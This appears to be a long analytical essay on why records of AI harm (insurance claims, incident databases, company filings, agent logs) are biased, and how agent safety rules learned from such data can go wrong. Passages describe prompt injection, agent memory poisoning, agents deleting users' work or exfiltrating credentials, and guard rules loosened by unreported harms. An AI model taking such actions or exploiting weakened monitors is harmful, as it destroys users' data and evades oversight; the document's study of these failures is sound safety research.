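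An exclusion for harm caused by AI gives the policyholder and the insurer a reason to argue about the cause. A policyholder who admits that a chatbot wrote the harmful advice may receive nothing, so they have an incentive to blame an employee who failed to check it. The insurer has an incentive to blame the chatbot. If the insurer wins, the file records AI as the cause but the claim goes unpaid, and a developer who keeps only paid claims will discard it. If the policyholder wins, the file records human error. Many policyholders will expect a refusal and never file a claim.

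Exclusions can therefore reduce recorded AI losses even when the harm has not changed. Suppose policyholders suffer 200 AI losses a year and claim for all of them under silent cover, and adjusters mark 40 of the claims as involving AI. If insurers then exclude AI from half of the policies and those policyholders stop claiming for AI losses, marked claims will fall to about 20.

A policy that expressly covers AI has the opposite effect. The policyholder gains by describing an ambiguous software fault as an AI failure, so recorded AI losses could rise without any new harm. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI expressly and to require a structured technical report before settling major claims. Such a report could establish the cause, but only for claims large enough to justify it.

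### An incident index for insurers

Because so few claims are labelled as AI losses, Trout and colleagues built an index from records other than insurance claims to find out whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use. They wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The index covers 2023 to 2025 and averages four series, each expressed relative to its starting value.

| Series | What it counts | Biases that the paper admits |
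|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Media attention raises the count, while growing under-reporting lowers it |
| OpenAI | Moderation actions, notices from users, and reports of child abuse material | Better detection raises the count, which also includes duplicates and prevented harms |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts and reports of child abuse material | Better detection raises the count, and part of the data is missing |
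| Lawsuits | Suits filed over generative or frontier AI | The count follows the legal market as well as the amount of harm |

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting level and a separate index of use to 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues take this to suggest that AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use, but they call the finding directional because it is based on three yearly data points and a noisy measure of harm.

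The relation for driverless cars also applies here, but it compares two years instead of two kinds of driver. The observed fall equals the true fall only if the same share of harm was recorded in 2023 and 2025. If that share halved, harm per unit of use fell by about 61%. If the share dropped from 10% to 2%, harm per unit of use hardly changed.

Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is the main bias in the public database, because journalists lose interest in AI failures as they become routine. That would exaggerate the improvement. Companies also have reason to hide failures in their own operations, and the researchers treat the true rate of those failures as unknown. The companies' detection figures have the opposite bias, because firms record more abuse as they invest in finding it. The researchers therefore consider their estimate of the improvement conservative on this point.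 However, including prevented harms or duplicates makes the estimate conservative only if their share is growing. A constant share cancels out, because each series is measured against its own past.

Trout and colleagues also recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the public incidents and the lawsuits and used only the companies' figures. They attribute that rise partly to missing data from 2023. The result therefore does not depend on any single series, but the recalculations do not test for a bias that several series share.

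The comparison within one company shows much less improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. The ratio of public incidents to companies' spending on AI models fell by 91% over two years. The two declines are not directly comparable, since better detection may have kept OpenAI's ratio from falling further and spending measures use differently from messages. But the gap shows how much the apparent improvement depends on who does the recording.

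The paper's contributors also have a commercial interest. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and other contributors work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. These companies gain if businesses think AI is risky enough to insure and insurers think it is safe enough to cover. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed, though the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. These commercial interests are a reason to check the choice of series, and the paper describes that choice in enough detail for readers to do so.

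### Settlements, delays and losses that nobody can claim

Even a correctly labelled claim may be unavailable to the people who could learn from it. Defendants often settle on condition that the other side keeps the terms secret. The insurer still has the file, but other insurers and developers do not. A public database of lawsuits may record that somebody sued but not what went wrong. It also omits claims that settle before anyone sues.

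Disclosure rules can change which claims insurers pay. Congress has required insurers and physicians to report every malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf. According to *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, small payments to dispose of weak claims have since become much less common. Paid claims from before the requirement therefore include more of these payments than later ones do, and a developer who pooled the two periods could mistake the drop for an improvement in care.

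Claims also take years to close. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, an average of five years passed between the injury and the end of the claim, and a third of claims took six years or more. AI changes much faster. Jang notes that a new release of driving software changes the risk abruptly, so the Waymo system of mid-2023 was a different risk from that of mid-2024. A rule learned from closed claims may therefore guard against failures of software no longer in use.

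Delays in claiming can also hide a rise in harm. Suppose a new system causes 100 harms in its first year, 200 in its second and 400 in its third, and each eventually leads to a claim. A fifth of the claims for each year's harms arrive in that same year, and another fifth arrive in each of the next four years. By the end of the third year, the insurer has received 60 claims for the first year's harms, 80 for the second's and 80 for the third's. The record shows no increase between the second and third years, although harm doubled.

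Actuaries correct for delays in reporting by using past delays to estimate how many claims are still to come. A new technology has no such history. Jang expects claims involving vehicles full of sensors to arrive faster than ordinary ones, so a correction based on human drivers' claims might overestimate how many are still to come. The delay could be longer when an agent corrupts a file and nobody notices at first.

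Some harms will never produce a claim. A claim requires a policy that covers the loss, and there may be none if the harm comes from a free model that an anonymous user has modified. The policy or the law must also treat the loss as payable. If an agent copies a customer list to a public server, the people on the list lose their privacy, but many will have no expense to claim. If someone later uses the list for fraud, the victims may claim from their banks, whose records will show the fraud but not the agent's role in it.

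## What public AI incident databases record and miss

Some harms that never lead to an insurance claim still become public because a journalist, a lawyer or the victim describes them. Three databases collect such accounts: the AI Incident Database, founded by McGregor; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Anyone can search them, and many studies of AI harm begin there. Safety rules learned from these databases depend on what reporters chose to cover and how each database handles the reports.

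### How the databases are built

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a news article, legal filing, academic paper or social media post. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's definition. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents around May 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit an article they happen to have read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to cover other languages.

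Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database in May 2024. One of them, the editor Daniel Atherton, had submitted 23%. According to the database's own history, its compilers found some early entries through Google searches and looked only at the first three pages of results.

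The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor finds its cases automatically. A news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD receives only the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept. A language model then sorts them into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. If a local reporter writes that a bank is refusing loans to a whole district but does not know that a model makes the decisions, the event will carry no AI tag and the OECD will not receive it.

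AIAAIC, like the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from anyone and has people review them. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes harms that stay private or build up slowly.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | News articles | News articles | News articles |
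| Who finds cases | Contributors and editors | Event Registry's software | Contributors |
| Who classifies them | Editors | A language model | Human reviewers |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm, or a hazard that could lead to it | Sudden public events, and controversies |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (about May 2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (about May 2026) | 905 incidents (May 2024) |

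*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, September 2026) combined the three databases, removed duplicates and screened out the OECD reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. A developer who used only the two databases with human editors would have had fewer than a third of these incidents.

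The databases also differ in what they include. Wei and Heim (2025) noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no agreed definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. AIAAIC has an entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, but Agarwal and Nene consider this case outside the OECD's definition. They also found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database had only six data fields in common. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows over time, so the criteria can change even within one database.

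Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on every factual claim. A developer who uses an entry as ground truth therefore treats an allegation as an established fact.

### Why the number of entries is not the number of incidents

The OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window. If related articles appear more than four days apart, it may treat them as separate events. For example, if a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a magazine examines the case two weeks later, and the victim's lawsuit makes the news months later, the monitor could list one incident three times.

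The database also includes articles that describe a general pattern or a possible weakness rather than a single event. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of self-harm involving chatbots and found 77 matching entries from 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles of this kind, three individual cases remained.

The opposite happens when a single entry covers many victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one for each family. They could not say exactly when it began, because nobody knows when the algorithm entered the process. Nor could they say exactly when it ended, because many of the children went into foster care. Reports on car crashes often group several together without the details an editor would need to separate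 them.

A widely used system can also repeat the same failure thousands of times. The AI Incident Database's editors proposed calling such repeats "variants" of a known incident. Having one entry per failure suits rule writers, who need to learn the mechanism only once, but it is a poor guide to how much harm each failure does.

These habits affect training as well as counting. A harm's expected number of entries is its recording propensity multiplied by the average number of entries per recorded harm. A classifier trained on the entries therefore gives extra weight to stories that stay in the news, which were already more likely to be recorded.

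Incident databases exclude some material because no incident is known to have happened. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, described a growing backlog of "issues" that did not meet the definition of an incident, which they called "eventy". An issue may be a known weakness that has not yet hurt anyone, or a harm that nobody has detected.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

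Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. The harm must be detected and attributed to AI, and someone must make a record of it that survives (recording). The record must then reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

Public AI incident databases are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and new, with a clear link to AI and an English-speaking victim who has the resources to complain. Examples are a shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral and draws a statement from the company, and a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. Both leave records that reporters can easily find.

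Other harms have a moderate chance of appearing in a public database because people detect and record them but then face an obstacle to making them public. A person who suspects that an algorithm discriminated against them may have to sue to prove it. Academic surveys uncover some incidents that the news media do not report. Governments may suppress reports of incidents related to terrorism.

Some harms are unlikely to be recorded. For example, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language might penalise people who live in certain postcodes. If no applicant can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist reports it, the lender may eventually replace the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

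Nobody has measured the pass rates at these filters, so the rates in the next table are invented. Multiplying them together gives the share of harms that is recorded, as with behaviours A and B.

| Filter | Acute chatbot failure | Slow credit-scoring harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Capture | 0.8 | 0.4 |
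| Scope | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All six | 0.42 | 0.009 |

If 1,000 chatbot failures and 1,000 credit-scoring harms occurred, about 420 of the chatbot failures and nine of the credit-scoring harms would reach the database. Each filter makes a chatbot failure at most 2.7 times as likely to pass as a credit-scoring harm, but all the filters together make it almost 50 times as likely to be recorded.

Improving one filter would do little to close this gap. If audits detected every credit-scoring harm, the number in the database would rise only from nine to about 17, because applicants would still have to learn that a model was responsible and a reporter would still have to consider the story worth reporting.

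### What the news media pick up

Because the databases rely on news, they record what interests reporters and their readers. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58. The paper warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and uses the database mainly to study how companies and the public react to failures.

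They also accept an earlier criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistake. One study did identify 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in a crash with an autonomous vehicle, but its author could draw on official investigations, which most incidents lack. A developer may learn from an article that a chatbot gave harmful advice without learning whether the fault lay in the model, its instructions or a document it had retrieved, and each of these faults would need a different rule.

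The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by inviting the companies involved to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have received a response since that effort began. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. If so, the technical detail available to developers is also skewed towards incidents that harmed organisations.

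In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) expect sensational or familiar topics, such as deepfake impersonations, to be over-reported. They expect problems in collecting data and building safeguards to be under-reported, because companies have little reason to publicise what they find in their own tests. People also hide unauthorised use of AI at work and in universities. Harms with no single starting event, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear at all.

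Li and colleagues analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most of them harmed people who had not used the system. An earlier study of 639 incidents across many kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the person using it. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems. This is plausible because a deepfake usually harms someone other than its maker. But over-reporting of deepfakes would also raise the recorded share of incidents that harm non-users, and the incident records alone cannot separate the two explanations.

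Which incidents the databases record also depends on language and geography. Of the 905 incidents AIAAIC had recorded by May 2024, 424 were in the United States and 21 in India, which has about four times as many people. Companies have deployed more AI in the United States, so this gap is not a measure of bias. But the Guardian was the most common source of reports in the AI Incident Database, and all the leading sources were American or European. An editor who reads those outlets is unlikely to learn of a harm that only Hindi newspapers cover.

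Changes in news coverage can also be mistaken for changes in harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some shrank, and others rose and fell. A shrinking share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. For example, if privacy stories rise from 100 to 150 a year while all incident stories rise from 500 to 1,500, the privacy share falls from 20% to 10%.

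*AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation on the OECD's system, reports that the number of incidents is increasing but their share of all AI-related news events is stable. Much of the increase may therefore reflect the growth of AI news. The stable share does not show that AI has stayed equally safe, because the number of news events about AI does not measure how much people use it.

Limits in data collection and changes in method also make trends harder to interpret. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in the AI Incident Database's reports in 2022 to limits in data collection rather than a real decline. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a separate method for the monitor's incidents before November 2024, so a jump around that date could come from the change.

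### Harms to children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) shows how these biases affect one group of victims, children. Jiao, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded the type of harm and the failure most directly involved.

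Sexualised depictions of children, often made with AI image tools, accounted for 316 incidents and sexual exploitation for another 131, together a third of the collection. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding from these counts that sexualisation is more common than dependency. A fake nude image that circulates in a school is a distinct event that parents, police and reporters can identify, whereas a child may become dependent on a chatbot over months without anyone outside the family knowing.

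Databases can record a slow harm when it ends in a sudden one. One recorded incident involves a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot character. The researchers note that such a relationship could end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. Children who became just as attached but came to no visible harm are much less likely to appear in the databases. A classifier trained on the recorded cases would therefore have few examples of the earlier stages, when intervention could help most.

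The study mainly argues that testing models is not enough, because the researchers coded 779 recorded incidents as failures in how people deployed, governed or relied on a system, and only 196 as technical failures of the model. The warning is reasonable, but the ratio is uncertain because a reporter can more easily find out that a company offered a chatbot to 13-year-olds than how its developers trained it. The two coders also agreed only moderately about the type of failure, and the researchers treat those findings as provisional.

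Every account in the collection came from an adult intermediary or an institution, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, not a child. The researchers did not code the country, so they cannot say where the children lived. Their codebook includes desensitisation as a psychological harm, but they assigned it to none of the 1,331 incidents. Desensitised children may be less likely to complain, so a count of zero is a poor measure of how many there are.

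### How the choice of sources sets the mix of harms

Besides news reports, public sources include advisories from software companies and security researchers, which describe a flaw in a program and often how to fix it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, produces a Top 10 list in which experts rank the main risks in software built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) combined 6,297 records from three security databases with 342 harm reports from AIAAIC to see whether the ranking matched the incidents. Both researchers help lead the Top 10 project.

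Almost 95% of the records were about security because the researchers chose three security databases and one database of harms. A biased hiring tool will not usually produce a security advisory, because it can work exactly as its programmers intended. Hypothetically, if misinformation featured in 1% of the advisories and half of the harm reports, it would make up about 3.5% of the combined records. With equal numbers of advisories and harm reports, it would make up 25.5%, even if the amount of misinformation in the world were the same.

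The researchers used a statistical model to correct the counts for labelling errors and then ranked 20 risks. Their ranking agreed only weakly with one by about 29 practitioners, scoring 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The practitioners' top risk was prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds a model text that overrides its instructions. It ranked 12th in the incident data. Misinformation ranked second in the incident data, but the practitioners put it 13th.

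Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low because developers defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed and become public. If they are right, a developer who dropped those defences because of the low ranking would make successful attacks more common. The poisoning of an AI agent's long-term memory also ranked lower in the incidents (16th) than among the experts (fourth). This threat is so new that the public record contains almost no cases.

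Misinformation's high rank should also be treated with caution. For 16 of the 20 risks, the researchers had no direct measure of what share of the relevant harm reports their classifier found, and assumed it was about 1%. Under that assumption, each report the classifier found stands for roughly 100. If misinformation is one of those 16 risks, the assumption could explain much of its rank.

Some labels also look doubtful. The researchers attribute the high count of "weaponized" abuse, 863 cases, to the category's breadth, which includes deepfakes and disinformation. But the collection has only 342 harm reports, so at least 521 of those cases must come from the security databases. Their original classifier assigned every record a category, although about 38% of the 1,200 records a reviewer checked belonged in none. When three language models could reject records, they placed 2,394 in none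 of the categories.

OWASP's 2026 ranking gives the expert vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. This limits how much a skewed incident record can distort the ranking, and it lets new threats onto the list before they have produced many incidents. But the experts have their own biases, including a tendency to repeat last year's list, and some of what they know presumably comes from the same publicised cases.

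### Comparing incidents with companies' own disclosures

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with their 9,001 incidents to see which kinds of harm companies had warned about.

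The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. They then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing. They could check this for 1,901 incidents.

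In half of the cases (950), the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the incident. In 845, it disclosed the type of risk both before and after, and in 99 only after. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

The gaps depended strongly on the kind of harm. The filings missed 33% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security flaws, but 98% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the supply of news, and concentration of power. For example, when the Gemini chatbot made by Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a student to die, Alphabet had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings. But when changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, Alphabet did not mention the relevant type of risk in its filings before or after.

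Chance does not explain this difference. A company that warns about many types of risk will match some incidents by luck, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. Luck alone would have produced earlier warnings for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with the actual 62% and 1%.

A missing warning does not prove that a company hid something or broke the law. SEC filings are meant to inform investors, and a public harm may not matter to investors if it costs the company nothing. Alternatively, the harm may have cost the company something that it failed to disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues had no data on costs, so they could not tell which explanation applied.

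A match is also weak evidence, because a general sentence about a company's AI could count as a warning. Two coders checked 94 matches and agreed in 89 cases that the passage described the harm that had occurred, but almost half of the valid matches relied on such general sentences. A stricter test would have found more incidents without a match, and even a test that accepted a warning about any AI harm would have left 26% of incidents unmatched.

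The share of incidents without a disclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents with a disclosed type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while the number without one stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter. Over part of that period, the proportion of large American companies naming AI as a material risk grew from 12% to 72%.

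The researchers could not estimate how many harms both records miss. Unlike the Dutch reviewers who searched patients' charts, they started from incidents already in a public database, so a harm that no reporter covered could not appear among the 1,901. The filings list possible risks rather than events, so the researchers could not use the overlap between the two records to estimate a total. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

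The comparison does establish that the two records favour different harms. A rule learned from company filings would cover failures that could cost the company money and almost ignore harm to society. News-based databases contain more harm to society, but only the harm that news outlets covered.

### What these records can support

The people who run the databases do not present them as representative samples. The OECD's *AI Incidents* says that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are a starting point and probably a small subset of the total. The databases are not meant to measure how often harm occurs, so criticism that they fail to do so applies to the people who use them that way.

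One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a harm is possible. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues point out that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response. Another school could require such a check without knowing how often the detector makes this mistake, but it could not tell from the incident whether having the detector is safer than having none.

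The databases can also provide a lower bound on the true number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so common that this bound is probably reasonable for most kinds of harm, even if a database contains some duplicates. It is more reliable for harms that get little coverage. With the invented pass rates above, 420 of 1,000 chatbot failures reach the database. If each produced three entries, there would be 1,260 entries, and the lower bound would be too high. At the same rate, the nine recorded credit-scoring harms would give only 27 entries. A lower bound for a heavily covered harm should therefore count distinct, verified cases.

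Ranking harms by their number of entries is harder to defend. Jiao and colleagues justify several of their policy priorities with incident counts, despite their own warning about what the counts mean. The 447 cases of sexualisation and exploitation are reason enough to act on those harms, whatever the true total, but not to give dependency a lower priority.

The databases are least useful for deciding what is safe. At the invented rates, there would be about a 42% chance that 100 credit-scoring harms left no entry.

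## Agent safety rules learned from logs and user feedback

A developer's logs contain technical detail that news reports lack, such as each command an agent ran and each file it touched. Several research systems published in 2026 use such logs to write or revise safety rules automatically. Even if a log records every action, a person or a model still has to judge which actions did harm.

### How AutoSpec revises a rule

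*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from rules written by experts and corrects them as evidence accumulates. An agent's tools and prompts keep changing, and experts rarely have time to update the rules to match.

The program needs a set of traces, each labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of predicates. A trace is a step-by-step record of what an agent did in a session. Predicates are yes-or-no tests, such as whether a command deletes files or whether a file is temporary. A rule combines predicates, and the program classifies a trace as unsafe if any step matches a rule.

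In each round, AutoSpec runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the mistakes, which Ma and colleagues call counterexamples. A rule is too broad if it flags a safe trace, and the rules are too narrow if they miss an unsafe one. AutoSpec then uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical statements from examples, to look for the shortest combination of predicates that is true of every missed unsafe trace and of no wrongly flagged safe trace.

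AutoSpec uses those predicates to propose edits, which can add a condition or an exception to a rule, drop a condition, or add a separate rule. It tests each candidate on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current rules. It stops when no mistakes remain, the score reaches a target, no edit improves the score, or the rounds run out.

In the paper's example, a rule flags every network call. The first round adds an exception for package managers because nine of the false alarms were package-manager scripts. The second round adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an outside host because a script stole credentials by a route the existing rule did not cover.

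The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are high. Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 291 traces, 191 from agents running code and 100 from simulated household robots.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 |
| Code, after AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
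| Robots, expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Robots, after AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

The paper presents these as results on held-out traces. However, the robot figures imply 52 unsafe traces, which is every unsafe robot trace in the dataset, and both final F1 scores equal those reported for the traces used in learning. A separate test on a held-out 30% of the traces gave F1 scores of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots, which are probably a better guide to performance on new cases.

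Ma and colleagues took the 91 unsafe code traces from RedCode, a benchmark of known risks in 25 categories. They had a language model, GPT-5.1-Codex, produce the 100 safe ones and told it to imitate the unsafe categories without triggering the security predicates. Annotators, not users, then labelled all the traces by hand. The experiment therefore tests how well AutoSpec learns when somebody has examined every case, so almost no harm goes unrecorded.

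In the intended use, labels would come from people approving or rejecting an agent's requests. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, most testers approved a dangerous command, so a program that labeled approved commands as safe would have learned from 910 wrong labels and 143 right ones.

### How an unnoticed harm weakens a good rule

Suppose a rule blocks every destructive file operation until the user approves it. Users approve 40 deletions of temporary files. Four of these destroy work, perhaps because a program had stored the only copy of a draft in a temporary folder. Nobody notices, so all 40 are labeled safe. Users also reject 40 other operations that would have done harm.

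The 40 approved deletions count as false alarms, so the program adds an exception for temporary files. This example is hypothetical. Ma and colleagues use the same exception to explain how edits work, but they don't describe it causing a loss.

| | F1 before the exception | F1 after the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Using the recorded labels | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Using the true labels | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The exception raises F1 even with the true labels, because it removes 36 unnecessary prompts and causes only four misses, and F1 gives a lost draft the same weight as an unnecessary prompt. But with the true labels, the four misses would become counterexamples in the next round, and the program could look for a predicate that separates them from the other 36 cases, such as whether another copy of the file exists. With the recorded labels, the program has no mistakes to correct, so it stops with a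 perfect score.

The exception also removes the prompt, so users no longer have a reason to check these deletions beforehand. If the agent later starts storing more important work in temporary folders, losses will grow without producing any rejected requests.

People can read written rules and object to them, which is one argument for using them. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with the explanations of a language-model classifier. The practitioners preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two equally in the rest. But they saw the correct label beside each trace, so the study did not test whether they would spot an exception based on wrong labels. An exception for temporary files looks sensible, and a reviewer would need to know about the lost drafts to question it.

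### Where other systems get their labels

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps a guard model fixed and gives it written policies learned from "sparse" user reports of its mistakes. The researchers simulated these reports by having the guard judge 50 or 60 benchmark cases each day and giving LiSA every case the guard got wrong, with the benchmark's label. Reports were sparse only because the guard made few mistakes, whereas real users would also miss some of them.

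With accurate reports, LiSA raised the guard's average F1 from 0.818 to 0.962. When the researchers flipped 20% of the reported labels at random, it still reached 0.917. LiSA resists such errors by ignoring a general policy until enough reports support it, which takes about five if none contradicts it. Random errors tend to contradict the correct reports, but unnoticed harms all make a permissive policy look safer than it is. Suppose that allowing the deletion of temporary files is right 90% of the time. If 40 users complained that the guard had wrongly blocked such a deletion and no one reported a harm, LiSA's cautious estimate of the policy's reliability would be 93%.

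Real reports are also likely to favour permissive rules. Users notice at once when the guard blocks their work, but may never find out that it let an agent leak their data. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 20 actions and wrongly allows 20 others, and users report 90% of the wrongful blocks and 10% of the wrongful permissions. LiSA would receive 18 reports for loosening the guard and two for tightening it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in live use may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

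In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model determines what counts as harm. The system runs an agent on benchmark tasks, diagnoses the failures, and edits the agent's instructions, rules, memory and tool permissions. It learned from 15 tasks, each run under normal conditions and five kinds of attack. On the other 185 tasks, the edits cut the success rate of attacks from 8.6% to 5.5% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 33.5% to 47.6%.

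GPT-5.5 both judged the sessions and proposed the edits. If it failed to detect a kind of harm, SHE would learn no rule against that harm, and the evaluation would not count the omission as a failure. A second benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, also showed an improvement, so the gains are less likely to depend on one model's scoring, but both models could still miss the same kinds of harm.

A benchmark's definition of harm may also differ from a user's. In one case, a user asked an agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone. The benchmark required the agent to recommend an app and leave the installation to the user, so SHE learned to block such installations. Many users who asked for the download would have approved it.

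In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), developers write checks in advance that describe possible incidents. After using a tool, the agent runs the relevant checks, such as whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If a check finds an incident, the agent tries to repair the damage and writes a rule to block similar plans in future. In the main tests, the developers based the checks on the benchmarks' lists of risks, so every risk in the tests had a check. In real use, the agent would not identify a harm as an incident or write a rule about it if no check described that harm.

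The checks for coding agents detected 542 of 567 incidents (96%), including every case in which the agent deleted a sensitive file or posted one online. All 25 misses were flaws in code the agent had written, such as bias or a missing default case. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low detection rates in some of these categories to agents that did not actually produce the intended flaw. Any real misses would fit the usual pattern, since a flaw in working code is harder to notice than a deleted file.

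*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticises SHE and similar systems for learning repeatedly from the same fixed tasks. Its system works through 1,024 tasks in sequence and can use only what it learned from earlier ones. The rate of unsafe outcomes was 14.0%, compared with 24.1% for a version of SHE adapted to the same conditions. Learning from tasks in sequence is closer to real use, but the benchmark still supplied official feedback after every task. None of these papers tests its system on flags from real users, so none measures how far such flags would skew the rules.

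### Outcomes that a rule prevents anyone from seeing

A rule also affects the evidence available for revising it. If it blocks a deletion, nobody can observe whether the deletion would have done harm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because outcomes are known only for cases that were allowed or selected for examination by an earlier decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits two 2017 papers, one led by Kleinberg and the other by Lakkaraju, with formalising the problem.

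The original example was bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analysed records in which judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of those missed a court date. Judges set bail for the other 31%, of whom 45% eventually got out. About 17% of all defendants therefore stayed in jail, and the overall rate of missed court dates could vary by up to 17 percentage points depending on what they would have done if released.

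*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how the 2017 researchers partly avoided this problem with a method called contraction. Courts assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm can pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, and researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 because they know what all of these defendants did after release. By this test, algorithms did better than some judges.

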